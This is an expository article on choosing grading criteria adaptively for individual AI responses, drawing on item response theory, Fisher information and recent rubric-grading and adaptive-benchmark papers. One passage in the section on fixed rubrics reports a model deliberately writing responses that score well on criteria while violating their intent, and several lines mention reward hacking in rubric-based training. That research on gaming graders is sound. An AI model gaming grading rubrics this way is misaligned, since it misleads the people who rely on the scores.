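# Adaptive selection of grading criteria for individual examples, and what adaptive testing theory says about it

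## Rubrics, judges and adaptive tests

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and exam answers, and AI developers now use them to grade responses that no program can check against one right answer, such as medical advice or research summaries. Checking every response against every criterion is expensive, and some criteria are irrelevant to some responses, so many systems now choose criteria separately for each case. Designers of tests for people faced the same problem with questions and developed computerized adaptive testing, in which the examinee's earlier answers determine the next question. Admissions tests such as the GRE and the GMAT have used it, and *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. Adaptive testing theory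 explains when choosing questions this way shortens a test without biasing its scores. How much of the theory applies to rubrics depends on how a system chooses its criteria and what the scores are for.

### How rubric grading works

An example is the unit of grading and consists of one prompt and the response, or competing responses, to it. A criterion is a statement that a response can satisfy or fail, such as "tells the user when to seek emergency care". A judge, which can be a person or a language model, gives a verdict of 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not.

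Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish three kinds of rubric, listed here from coarsest to finest. Holistic rubrics call for one overall judgment, analytic rubrics call for a separate score on each of several dimensions, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Atomic rubrics are most like test questions, since a yes-or-no verdict has the same form as a right or wrong answer.

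To turn verdicts into a score, the usual method gives each criterion a number of points, or weight, and takes the weighted fraction of the criteria that the response satisfies. With weights w and verdicts x, this pass share is

pass share = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this formula with 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, meaning errors to avoid, had a weight of 0.9 and were worded positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a response satisfied the criterion by avoiding the error.

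Other systems give errors negative weights, but they calculate scores differently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a response earns credit for every error it avoids. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the total positive points available and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric has one desired property worth 1 point and one error worth −1. A response with neither scores 0.5 under the first formula and 0 under the second. Although the pass share is a very common way to score responses, some systems don't add up points at all. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for web-searching agents, the criteria form a tree, and failing a "critical" criterion fails the whole branch above it. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the entire rubric and asking for a single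 rating from 1 to 10, which did better in their training runs than the weighted sum.

Language models now do most of the judging, and what the judge sees is a design choice. In *RuACT* (2026), the judge receives the user's query, the final answer and the numbered criteria, but no weights, reference answer or competing responses. Its instructions deliberately require a literal reading, so the response "Apples are red" satisfies the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". A judge can grade the criteria one at a time or all together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) treats grading one at a time as the primary mode because of the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences the ratings of the others. Psychologists documented this effect in human raters about a century ago, and later work found related effects in model judges.

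Grading each criterion in a separate call is cleaner but costs more. Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to grade three research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria in total, which required 5,586 verdicts. Adaptive selection is supposed to reduce this expense.

Rubric scores have three main uses. One is evaluation, as in that comparison of research assistants. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, is much larger. Hundreds of physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for its roughly 5,000 dialogues, according to *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Another use is as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the model in training, had a judge score them, and updated the model towards the higher-scoring ones. On HealthBench, their best variant beat a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings given without a rubric by up to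 31% in relative terms.

The remaining use is preference labelling, where the judge decides which of two responses is better and its labels are used to train a reward model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, score both responses on a handful of safety rules, average the scores and label the response with the higher average as preferred. Only the comparison matters here, so an error that moves both scores equally does no harm, though it would in an evaluation.

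### The two-parameter model

The pass share has an obvious weakness once different responses face different criteria: a response that faced easy ones looks better. Item response theory, the statistical basis of most adaptive tests, deals with this by separating the examinee from the questions. It supposes that each examinee has an unobserved level of ability and that each question, or item, has fixed properties of its own. For rubrics the unobserved quantity is the latent quality of the response, written θ. The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability P that a response of quality θ satisfies a criterion:

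P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter b is the criterion's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The parameter a is the discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality; at θ = b the slope of the curve is a/4. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the convention is to set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Multiple-choice tests often add a third parameter for the chance of guessing right, and setting it to zero gives back the formula above. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same curve with one value of a shared by all items.

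Suppose a user asks a chatbot about chest pain, and a judge grades the reply on five criteria. The values of a and b in the table are made up for illustration, and the last three columns are calculated using the formula.

| Criterion | a | b | P at θ = −1 | P at θ = 0 | P at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: uses plain language | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| B: names plausible causes | 1.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
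| C: asks about other symptoms | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| D: says when to seek emergency care | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| E: handles current medication correctly | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Nearly every reply satisfies D, and very few satisfy E. Suppose the judge checks only three of the five criteria and gives each equal points. The same reply of average quality would on average pass a share of 0.74 on A, B and D, but only 0.26 on B, C and E. Adaptive tests score people on an estimate of θ rather than percentage correct because the estimate takes difficulty into account.

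### The adaptive loop

Before an adaptive test can begin, its designers calibrate a pool of items by giving them to many examinees, sometimes as many as a thousand, and estimating a and b for each item from the answers. Testing then starts from a provisional estimate of the examinee's ability, usually the average. The program selects the item expected to give the most information about an examinee at that level, as measured by Fisher information, then records the answer and updates the estimate. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of items or a small enough standard error, and the last estimate is the score.

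The chest-pain rubric can go through the same steps, with the response as the examinee and the criteria as the items. θ starts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate at each step is the most probable value of θ. At θ = 0, the most informative criterion is B. If the response satisfies B, the estimate rises to 0.49, and the most informative remaining criterion is C, which is harder. If the response then fails C, the estimate falls to 0.26. Had the response failed B instead, the estimate would have dropped to −0.49, and the easier criterion A would have come next.

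If the rule is to stop after two verdicts, the score is 0.26. If the judge had also checked the other three criteria, and the reply had satisfied A and D and failed E, the estimate would have been 0.32, so skipping them made little difference here. But neither estimate is precise, because five yes-or-no verdicts provide little information about θ, whatever their order. The uncertainty about θ, measured as a standard deviation, starts at 1, falls to about 0.74 after two verdicts, and would still be 0.68 after all five.

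Each update multiplies the probabilities of the separate verdicts, which is valid only under local independence, the assumption that verdicts on different criteria are unrelated once θ is fixed. If two criteria say nearly the same thing, the loop counts the same evidence twice.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, run this loop on real rubrics during reward training. They replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape, so that the difficulty of the criteria affects how responses rank. Under the logistic model, two responses judged on every criterion rank by the summed discrimination of the criteria they satisfy, regardless of difficulty.

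The analogy is imperfect. An examinee answers questions during the test, but a response is complete before the judge starts, so adaptive selection saves only the judge's effort. Test items usually have an answer key, whereas rubric verdicts come from a judge who can be wrong. Rubrics are also often written for a single prompt, so a new prompt brings new criteria, with no past responses from which to estimate a and b. Yazdani and colleagues train a network to predict both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion. A testing agency would consider this a poor substitute for trying the items out, and whether it is good enough for grading has to be tested empirically.

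### Adaptive benchmarks are a different thing

Most published work that applies adaptive testing to language models uses it to choose benchmark questions for a model, not grading criteria for individual examples. In that work, the examinee is the model, θ is its general ability, and an item is a whole question.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that follows the classical procedure closely. Its developers calibrated five benchmarks on the recorded answers of more than 3,000 models, using the three-parameter version of the model. Testing starts at θ = 0. At each step the program picks at random among the five most informative questions, to avoid overusing the same few, and then updates the estimate. It stops when the standard error falls below a threshold, after at least 30 questions and at most 500. The paper reports up to 90%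 fewer items. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 items, the reduction was even larger: ATLAS needed 41 on average, with a mean absolute error of 0.157 on an ability scale that runs from about −3 to 3. TinyBenchmarks, a fixed subset, used 97 questions there and had an error of 0.198. Both errors measure distance from the estimate that the whole question bank would give, so they show how closely the short test reproduces the long one, but not whether the long one measures the right thing.

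This approach is already in use. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues built adaptive testing into HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework, and calibrated question difficulties on 183 models and over 78,000 questions. Balkır and colleagues extended the method to graded scores, including scores from model judges. Using 2% of the full evaluation budget, they obtained rankings that correlated at 0.75 (Kendall's τ) with those from full testing.

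These savings can't be assumed to carry over to rubrics. HellaSwag has a very large pool of questions, and thousands of models have answered the same ones, which makes the calibration reliable. A rubric of 7 to 20 criteria is shorter than ATLAS's minimum test. The savings also differ in kind, since an adaptive benchmark reduces the number of questions a model must answer, while adaptive rubric grading reduces the number of verdicts on an existing answer. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) falls between the two. Its items are rubric criteria, but its examinees are AI systems, so it selects criteria that distinguish between systems rather than criteria that suit a particular response.

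### Writing, selecting and weighting

In papers on rubrics, the word "adaptive" covers three distinct operations. Writing creates new criteria. Selecting picks some criteria from an existing pool and leaves the rest unjudged. Weighting changes how much each verdict counts.

Writers of criteria may or may not look at the responses first. The annotators of *RubricBench* (2026) drafted theirs without seeing any, to prevent what the paper calls post-hoc bias, while *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to write criteria both with and without a sample response. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing responses from the current model and a reference model, to catch faults that the original rubric missed. The adaptive loop cannot rank a new criterion until someone estimates its difficulty and discrimination.

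Reweighting criteria does not reduce the number of judgments needed. POW3R and DIVA, two methods that Yazdani and colleagues compare with their own, adjust the weights according to how much the verdicts or scores vary across the current responses. Both therefore need a judgment on every criterion, including any that end up with a weight of zero.

Points are also easy to confuse with discrimination. Points are a value judgment about how much a criterion should count, while discrimination is a statistical fact about how much can be inferred about overall quality from a verdict on that criterion, for a given set of responses. In the chest-pain rubric, a physician might well give the most points to D, the emergency advice. But D is tied for the lowest discrimination and almost every reply passes it, so the adaptive loop would reach it last.

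Some systems combine the operations. *Open Rubric System* (2026) keeps a general guideline fixed and derives new criteria and weights for each pair of responses.

### What a selection can depend on

Selection rules differ most in the information they use. That information determines whether selection is ignorable, meaning that an analyst can leave the choice of criteria out of the statistical model.

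Some rules select criteria using only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, at Google Research, keep a tree of over 100 yes-or-no health criteria. Starting at the root, a language model follows only the branches relevant to the user's question and background, and the judge checks the criteria at the ends of those branches. *Health-SCORE* (2026) has a model rate each criterion's relevance to the question on a five-point scale and keeps those with high ratings. In the chest-pain case, a prompt-only rule might drop criterion E if the user had mentioned no medication, and it would then drop E for every reply to that prompt, good or bad.

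Other rules use earlier verdicts to choose the next criterion, as the adaptive loop does when a pass on B leads to C. Yazdani and colleagues apply the rule to a group of eight responses at once. They next choose the criterion with the most expected information summed over the group, then judge all eight responses on it. The criteria used for one response therefore depend partly on the verdicts on the other seven.

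A rule can also use the text of the response directly, often without anyone thinking of it as selection. Rao and Callison-Burch allow their judge to return "cannot assess" when a response gives too little to go on, and under one setting the criterion then drops out of the score. If the chest-pain reply ignores the user's medication and the judge fails it on E, its pass share with equal points is 3 out of 5. If the judge instead returns "cannot assess", the same reply gets 3 out of 4, so it benefits from the omission.

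Finally, a selection rule can select criteria on which competing responses differ. For their preference labels, Li and colleagues want to use the five rules, from a pool of 100 safety rules, on which the two responses differ most, with some allowance for relevance to the prompt. Finding those five exactly would require scoring both responses on all 100, so they train a classifier to predict them from the prompt and the two responses. If two chest-pain replies both use plain language and both give the emergency advice, this kind of selection rule would skip A and D and choose a criterion on which the replies differ, perhaps C.

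## Choosing criteria by their relevance to the prompt

The simplest selection rules use only the prompt and keep the criteria that apply to it. A criterion is relevant to a prompt if a good response to that prompt should satisfy it. It is informative if the verdict would help separate good responses from bad ones. Relevance depends only on the prompt and the criterion, so a system can determine it before any response exists. How informative a criterion is also depends on how well responses tend to satisfy it.

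### Relevance without information, and the reverse

In the chest-pain rubric, criterion D (says when to seek emergency care) is clearly relevant, but nearly all replies satisfy it, weak or strong, so a pass reveals very little about quality. The criterion "names the clinical guideline it relies on" could have the opposite problem. If better replies tend to name a guideline, the verdict would help predict quality, but someone with chest pain has no use for the name, and a reply without it is no worse. An evaluator might be able to use such a criterion as a proxy for quality, but in reward training it would teach the model to cite guidelines to people who have no use for them.

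Broad criteria often seem relevant to a prompt without helping to distinguish good responses from bad ones. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had language models choose between a physician's response and a deliberately poor one on HealthBench prompts. The models used no rubric, 5 general criteria, 37 criteria shared by many prompts, or the criteria that physicians had written for that prompt. The prompt-specific criteria worked best. With broader ones, good and bad responses often both passed, which left many ties. However, the test favours specific criteria, because the poor responses came from a model that had to follow rubrics for unrelated prompts.

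A criterion can also distinguish between responses without showing which is better. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives length as an example. Many pairs of responses differ in length, but the response that a length criterion favours may win only about half the time.

Their results also show that criteria that apply to fewer prompts can predict human preferences at least as well. They mined 20 reusable criteria from human preference data, and 11.5 of the 20 (58%) applied to a typical prompt. They then picked 20 again, keeping criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. Only 34% of the new set applied to a typical prompt, but judges using it predicted human preferences 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%. (The applicability figures come from one dataset, and the accuracy figures are averages over four.) Auto-Rubric, an earlier method, reached 68.7% with 20 criteria,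 of which only 3% applied to a typical prompt. That is less than one criterion per prompt, so the judges were probably relying mostly on their own preferences, and these small differences in accuracy are weak evidence for any of the sets.

### RubricsTree: walking down a tree of criteria

RubricsTree, Zhang and colleagues' tree of health criteria, is the most fully described system that selects criteria by relevance. Eight health researchers and engineers and a lead physician designed the tree after reviewing about 4,000 real user queries. Broad capabilities such as medical skill are at the top, with narrower topics below. Each criterion has a trigger condition describing the queries it is meant for.

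The tree also sets the weights. The root has a weight of 1, which is divided equally among its children, and each child's share is divided the same way. If the root had two branches, one with two criteria and the other with five, each criterion would get 0.25 on the first branch and 0.10 on the second. A criterion's weight therefore depends on how the branches leading to it split, and physicians don't set it directly.

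A language model called the router walks down the tree and gives each criterion it reaches a relevance score between 0 and 1, which combines the relevance of every step on the path. The router also sets a threshold for each query, which is lower for emergencies so that more criteria qualify. Criteria at or above the threshold are active, and the score for each broad dimension is the share of its active criteria that the response passes.

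The published prompt for the HealthBench experiments includes the whole catalogue at once and instructs the model to select every criterion that relates strongly to the query, would significantly improve the response, and has a trigger condition that fits.

Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree's judgments with those of six experts, one of them a physician. They used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures agreement between scores, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on individual verdicts after correcting for chance agreement. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect. RubricsTree had an ICC of 0.876 and a kappa of 0.787. The baseline, an existing method that rates responses against general principles, had an ICC of 0.291 and a kappa of 0.431.

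That is a big improvement, but the router may have had little to do with it. RubricsTree also replaced general ratings with yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that experts had curated, and Zhang and colleagues themselves credit the yes-or-no criteria for the gain. Their routing ablation compares three ways of choosing the active criteria:

| Router | Agreement with experts' choice of criteria | Seconds per query |
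|---|---|---|
| Similarity between text embeddings | 61.25% | 3.2 |
| A separate model call for each criterion | 76.14% | 64.2 |
| Walking down the tree | 80.61% | 5.6 |

Walking down the tree is more than ten times as fast as checking each criterion separately, and a little more accurate. But the ablation covers only the choice of criteria. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the final scores would match the experts' with another router or with every criterion used, so it is unclear how much of the rise in ICC comes from routing.

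The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it looks. When experts chose the criteria from scratch, they had also chosen 73.4% of the criteria the router picked (precision), and the router found 69.4% of the criteria they had chosen (recall). Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that the experts marked only about a third of the criteria as relevant, so a router that activated nothing would be right about two-thirds of the time, more often than the embedding method. Recall rose to 89.5% when experts corrected the router's list instead of making their own. But people who start from a list tend to accept what is on it, so the from-scratch recall of 69.4% is the safer figure to use.

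### Health-SCORE: rating each criterion

*Health-SCORE* selects criteria by rating their relevance to the conversation, without using a tree. Its developers, at the health company Optum, condensed HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks into 29 general ones. Ratings run from 1 (no meaningful connection) to 5 (central to a correct answer). The developers chose one threshold for keeping a criterion and did not change it for new models or datasets. On average, 11.5 of the 29 criteria remain.

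The selection matched human rubrics with 83% accuracy. This result varied little (a standard deviation of 1%) when the developers changed the model, the temperature, the amount of reasoning or the wording of the prompt. The selector is therefore stable, but it could still make the same mistakes every time. The comparison treats a criterion as applicable if it corresponds to something in the physicians' rubric for the conversation, and physicians can leave out things that apply. A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between missing relevant criteria and including irrelevant ones, a difference that matters a great deal for the score.

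The developers also tried using all 29 criteria every time. On HealthBench's health-data tasks, GPT-5 scored 0.597 with selected criteria and 0.486 with all of them. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.345 with selected criteria and 0.051 with all of them. Scores were higher with selected criteria in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

These numbers measure the quality of the models' responses, which a judge graded on separate, human-written rubrics. The models had the Health-SCORE criteria in their prompts, and some had also trained on them as rewards. One of the 29 criteria calls for a combination therapy, and another for the SOAP format, a standard layout for clinical notes. A model that tries to satisfy both in every reply will write some replies that don't suit the prompt, even if the grading is accurate. The ablation is therefore good evidence that irrelevant criteria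 make bad instructions, but only indirect evidence that they make grading worse.

### AdaRubric: writing criteria for the task

Both health systems choose from a pool of criteria that people have checked. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) describes AdaRubric, a system for grading AI agents that has no such pool. A language model reads the task description and writes five dimensions of quality, each with a weight and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. For a task that involves calling several software services in sequence, these might include choosing the right service and recovering from errors. The system stores the rubric and reuses it for other tasks of the same type.

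On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, scores from a generic fixed rubric correlated with human judgments at 0.51. A fixed template for the domain raised the correlation to 0.65, and rubrics written for each task raised it to 0.72. The full system, which also combines and filters scores differently, reached 0.79. These results support adaptive rubrics, as Ding argues, but moving from the generic rubric to the domain template brought twice the gain of moving from the template to task-specific rubrics.

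The main weakness of writing criteria is that there is no list to check them against for omissions. Human experts rated AdaRubric's dimensions almost as highly as expert-written ones, but noticed that it sometimes missed specialised dimensions, such as handling CAPTCHAs. Dhole measured omissions on HealthBench with an automatic similarity test. When a model wrote criteria without examples, it left 56% of the physicians' criteria unmatched. Showing it rubrics for similar prompts reduced this to 41%.

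A system can also write a large pool of criteria and then select from it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, did this for four legal tasks with 58 to 73 expert criteria each. Their pools covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average. But when they ranked each pool without looking at the expert rubric and kept the top 60, coverage fell to 34.9%. Choosing 60 with the expert rubric in view kept the full 87.6%, so the ranking caused the drop, not the limit of 60. The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, and they note that a rare but important requirement can score badly on that measure. Four tasks is a small sample, and a language model decided which criteria matched. Still, the gap is too large to have been closed by writing better criteria alone.

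### What a routing error costs

Suppose ten criteria of equal weight apply to a prompt and a response satisfies eight of them. Its pass share should be 0.80. The table shows what happens when the router gets one criterion wrong.

| Routing error | Pass share | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a criterion the response fails | 8/9 = 0.89 | +0.09 |
| Misses a criterion the response satisfies | 7/9 = 0.78 | −0.02 |
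| Adds an irrelevant criterion, and the judge fails it | 8/11 = 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Adds an irrelevant criterion, and the judge passes it | 9/11 = 0.82 | +0.02 |

If a response passes a share s of k criteria, omitting one it fails raises the score by s/(k − 1), and adding an irrelevant one that the judge fails lowers it by s/(k + 1). Both errors are largest when the rubric is short and the response otherwise does well. Unequal weights can make them much larger. If the only criterion a response fails carries 30% of the weight, the score should be 0.70, but it becomes 1.00 if the router omits that criterion.

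In safety cases, missing a failure matters more than wrongly adding a criterion, partly because of the size of the change in score and partly because the error is harder to detect. A wrongly added criterion produces a recorded verdict, so a reviewer who questions a score of 0.73 can find the verdict and remove it. If the router drops criterion D and the chest-pain reply never mentions emergency care, the reply gets a good score and no verdict records the omission.

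Such misses may be common. If a response has two failures and misses are independent, RubricsTree's recall of 69.4% means that the judge would receive the criteria for both only 48% of the time. In a tree, misses aren't independent, because rejecting a branch removes every criterion on it. Errors also build up across levels. A router that makes the right decision 95% of the time at each of three levels reaches a given relevant criterion only 86% of the time.

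A router's misses don't bias the average score if they are unrelated to what the response got wrong. In the example, the router would miss a satisfied criterion eight times out of ten and a failed one twice, so the average score would still be exactly 0.80. But the router and the model writing the response both start from the same prompt, so they may overlook the same details. If a user mentions a blood thinner only in passing, the model may overlook it, and the router may too and drop the criterion on medication. The misses then fall mostly on failed criteria, which raises the average score.

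Selection errors have somewhat different effects in reward training. Health-SCORE compares eight responses to the same prompt, all graded on the same selected criteria, and rescales their rewards within the group. An irrelevant criterion that gets the same verdict for all eight makes no difference after rescaling. If a relevant criterion is missed, the model gets no reward for satisfying it on that prompt.

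Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their router may leave out rare but safety-critical criteria. One of their remedies is the lower threshold for emergencies, which helps only if the router detects the emergency. Making some criteria required is more reliable, because no router can then drop them.

### The case for one fixed rubric

A fixed rubric avoids routing errors. Anyone can read it, two laboratories can apply the same one, and updating a router can't shift its scores. It also simplifies comparison, since every response is graded on the same criteria. And people can test and repair a rubric they use repeatedly. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses that would score well on a criterion while violating its intent. They then edited the criteria to close the loopholes, and the success rate of these attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, with little change in how well judges agreed.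 Nobody could do this for a rubric used for only one prompt. As Roy and colleagues note, though, a flaw in a shared rubric affects everything graded with it.

Irrelevant criteria can cause two different problems, dilution and noise, though both are usually described as noise. Suppose a fixed rubric has 29 criteria, of which 10 apply to the prompt, and two responses satisfy 8 and 4 of those 10. On the relevant criteria they score 0.80 and 0.40. If the judge passes both responses on the other 19, the scores become 0.93 and 0.79. This dilution shrinks the gap from 0.40 to 0.14 but leaves the order unchanged. It does the most harm when someone reads the score against an absolute standard, because 0.79 looks respectable for a response that failed six of the ten relevant criteria.

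Strictly speaking, irrelevant criteria add noise when their verdicts vary from one response to another. If each of those 19 verdicts were a coin toss, the weaker response would score higher about 7% of the time. Real judges are more consistent than that, so the harm to rankings may often be modest. The judge also has to give 29 verdicts instead of 10, which is the work that selection was supposed to reduce.

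Several systems keep part of the rubric fixed, as *Open Rubric System* does with its general guideline. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses eight fixed rubrics to judge agents that operate phones and computers. Seven are for types of task, and a general one is used when the router finds no match. A model can then add up to two checks taken from the user's instruction, such as whether new text is at the top of a note. In one test, the full system judged success correctly 86.9% of the time. Accuracy was 84.9% without the added checks, 85.2% without the fixed rubrics and 81.5% with neither.

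Because relevance depends only on the prompt, a benchmark developer can run the router once, have experts correct its choices, and publish the resulting list of criteria for every prompt. Each prompt then has a fixed rubric without the irrelevant criteria. A system that grades live conversations can't do this because its prompts are new, so experts can't correct the router's misses before they affect the scores.

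## Choosing the criterion that carries the most information

Even after a router drops the irrelevant criteria, the remaining list can be too long to judge in full. To shorten such a list, adaptive tests rank items by Fisher information, which measures how much a verdict should narrow the estimate of latent quality on average. Fisher information depends on the response's latent quality, so the most useful criterion for a weak response may be nearly useless for a strong one.

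### Where the formula comes from

A response of quality θ satisfies a criterion with probability P. If x is the verdict, the log-likelihood of θ is x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P), and its slope shows how strongly the verdict pushes the estimate of θ up or down. Under the two-parameter logistic model the slope simplifies to a(x − P), the discrimination times the gap between the verdict and its probability. A pass pushes the estimate up with force a(1 − P), and a failure pushes it down with force aP. These pushes cancel on average, so Fisher information is the average of their squares:

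I = P × [a(1 − P)]² + (1 − P) × [aP]² = a²P(1 − P)

Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, give the formula I = P′²/(P(1 − P)), which also works for other response curves. Here P′ is the slope of the curve. The numerator is larger when a small change in quality changes the chance of passing more. The denominator is the variance of the verdict, which acts as noise. For the logistic curve, P′ = aP(1 − P), so the formula gives the same result as before.

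The information is highest when θ equals b, where P is one half and the information is a²/4. We learn nothing from a verdict that everyone can predict. But an uncertain verdict is informative only if the uncertainty comes from not knowing how good the response is. If a judge decided a criterion by tossing a coin, P would be one half for every response, but a would be zero and so would the information.

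Under local independence, the log-likelihoods of separate verdicts add up, and so does their information. Antal, Erős and Imre (2010) give the standard error of the estimate in *Computerized adaptive testing* as 1/√I, where I is the total information over all the items used, so halving the standard error takes four times the information. The calculation still holds when items are chosen along the way. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011) explain in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* that the likelihood is still a product over items, provided that each choice depends only on earlier answers.

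A prior also adds information, exactly 1 in the case of a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. Without a prior, a response that has passed every criterion so far has no finite estimate of θ, because the likelihood keeps rising with θ. Antal and colleagues list this problem among the drawbacks of adaptive tests, and it would occur very often with short rubrics.

### The chest-pain rubric, step by step

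The table gives each chest-pain criterion's information at the starting estimate, θ = 0, and at the two estimates that can follow a verdict on B.

| Criterion | a | b | I at θ = −0.49 | I at θ = 0 | I at θ = 0.49 | Peak (a²/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: uses plain language | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| B: names plausible causes | 1.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| C: asks about other symptoms | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
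| D: says when to seek emergency care | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| E: handles current medication correctly | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

These values account for the order in which the adaptive loop took the criteria: B first with 0.56, then C with 0.33 after a pass or A with 0.22 after a failure. (D, the emergency advice, is never near the top.)

Criterion E has the highest information peak, but only for very good replies. A pass on E as the first verdict would raise the estimate to 1.24, much higher than a pass on B would. But an average reply has only a 4% chance of passing E, and a failure would lower the estimate by just 0.06. Fisher information weights the size of each change by its probability, so B carries much more information than E for an average reply. A reply that passes both B and C reaches an estimate of 0.93, where E becomes the best choice.

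A short rubric gives an imprecise estimate of θ. At θ = 0 the five criteria have a total information of 1.14, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.94 without the prior. The prior adds information of 1, almost as much as all five verdicts, which is why the estimates stay so close to zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 with verdicts alone would take about 20 criteria as informative as B is at its peak.

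The rule tends to favour very sharp criteria because information grows with the square of a, but a sharp criterion is informative only over a narrow range. With a = 5, the information is 6.25 when θ equals b and only 0.17 when θ is one unit away, where a criterion with a = 1 still has 0.20. An error of one unit is quite possible after a couple of verdicts, when the uncertainty is still about 0.74. Chang and Ying therefore recommend using less discriminating items early and saving the sharp ones for later. They also construct a case in which discrimination grows without limit and the estimate gets stuck at a wrong value however long the test continues.

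When items have equal discrimination, choosing the most informative one each time provably makes the ability estimate converge to the true ability. In the long run, the estimate is as precise as if the items had been chosen with the true ability known from the start. This guarantee applies to very long tests, whereas a rubric has at most a few dozen criteria.

### Fixing the order in advance

Static selection takes less computation than adaptive selection because it ranks the criteria once, before any verdict. At θ = 0, the static order for the chest-pain rubric is B, C, A, E, D. If the reply passes B, the adaptive rule also takes C next. If the reply fails B, the adaptive rule takes A, which carries 0.22 information, instead of C, which carries 0.18. The uncertainty after two verdicts would be about 0.76 with A and 0.77 with C. In a small pool, adapting to the verdicts often changes very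 little.

Evidence from adaptive benchmarks suggests that adapting matters more when fewer questions are asked. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested pretraining checkpoints of six models and measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 10 random questions and ordinary accuracy, the average distance was 20.0 places. Estimating latent ability from 10 random questions reduced it to 14.1, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive choice added little.

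They also compared their method with metabench, a fixed subset of about 143 questions per benchmark. The rank distances were nearly equal (8.6 for adaptive choice and 8.7 for metabench), but scores varied far less from one checkpoint to the next with adaptive choice (a total variation of 5.5, against 17.9). A checkpoint can be anything from a near-random word predictor to a capable model, so no fixed set of questions suits all of them. Responses to a single prompt from a single model usually differ much less than checkpoints do.

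Selecting by information also helps avoid faulty items, because they tend to have low discrimination. This benefit doesn't depend on adapting. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, included an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions when chosen at random and 0.01 when chosen by their method. A vague criterion that judges interpret inconsistently should also have low discrimination and therefore rank lower.

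In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared adaptively chosen questions with fixed sets on six safety benchmarks. They measured the rank correlation between models' scores on the chosen questions and on the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 questions, six adaptively chosen questions gave a correlation of 0.91, six fixed questions gave 0.88, and six random ones gave 0.73. With 38 questions, the fixed set did slightly better than adaptive selection (0.95 against 0.94), and random questions reached 0.93.

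The results from a static set also depend on how its questions are chosen. The simplest method is to add up each question's information over all the training models and take the questions with the highest totals. On Anthropic's red-teaming benchmark, 51 questions chosen this way gave a correlation of 0.68, lower than the 0.78 from random questions. Adding questions one at a time, each chosen to reduce the models' remaining standard errors as much as possible, gave 0.87, and adaptive selection gave 0.91. Choosing by total information probably does worse because it keeps adding questions suited to the same group of models, long after their abilities are well known.

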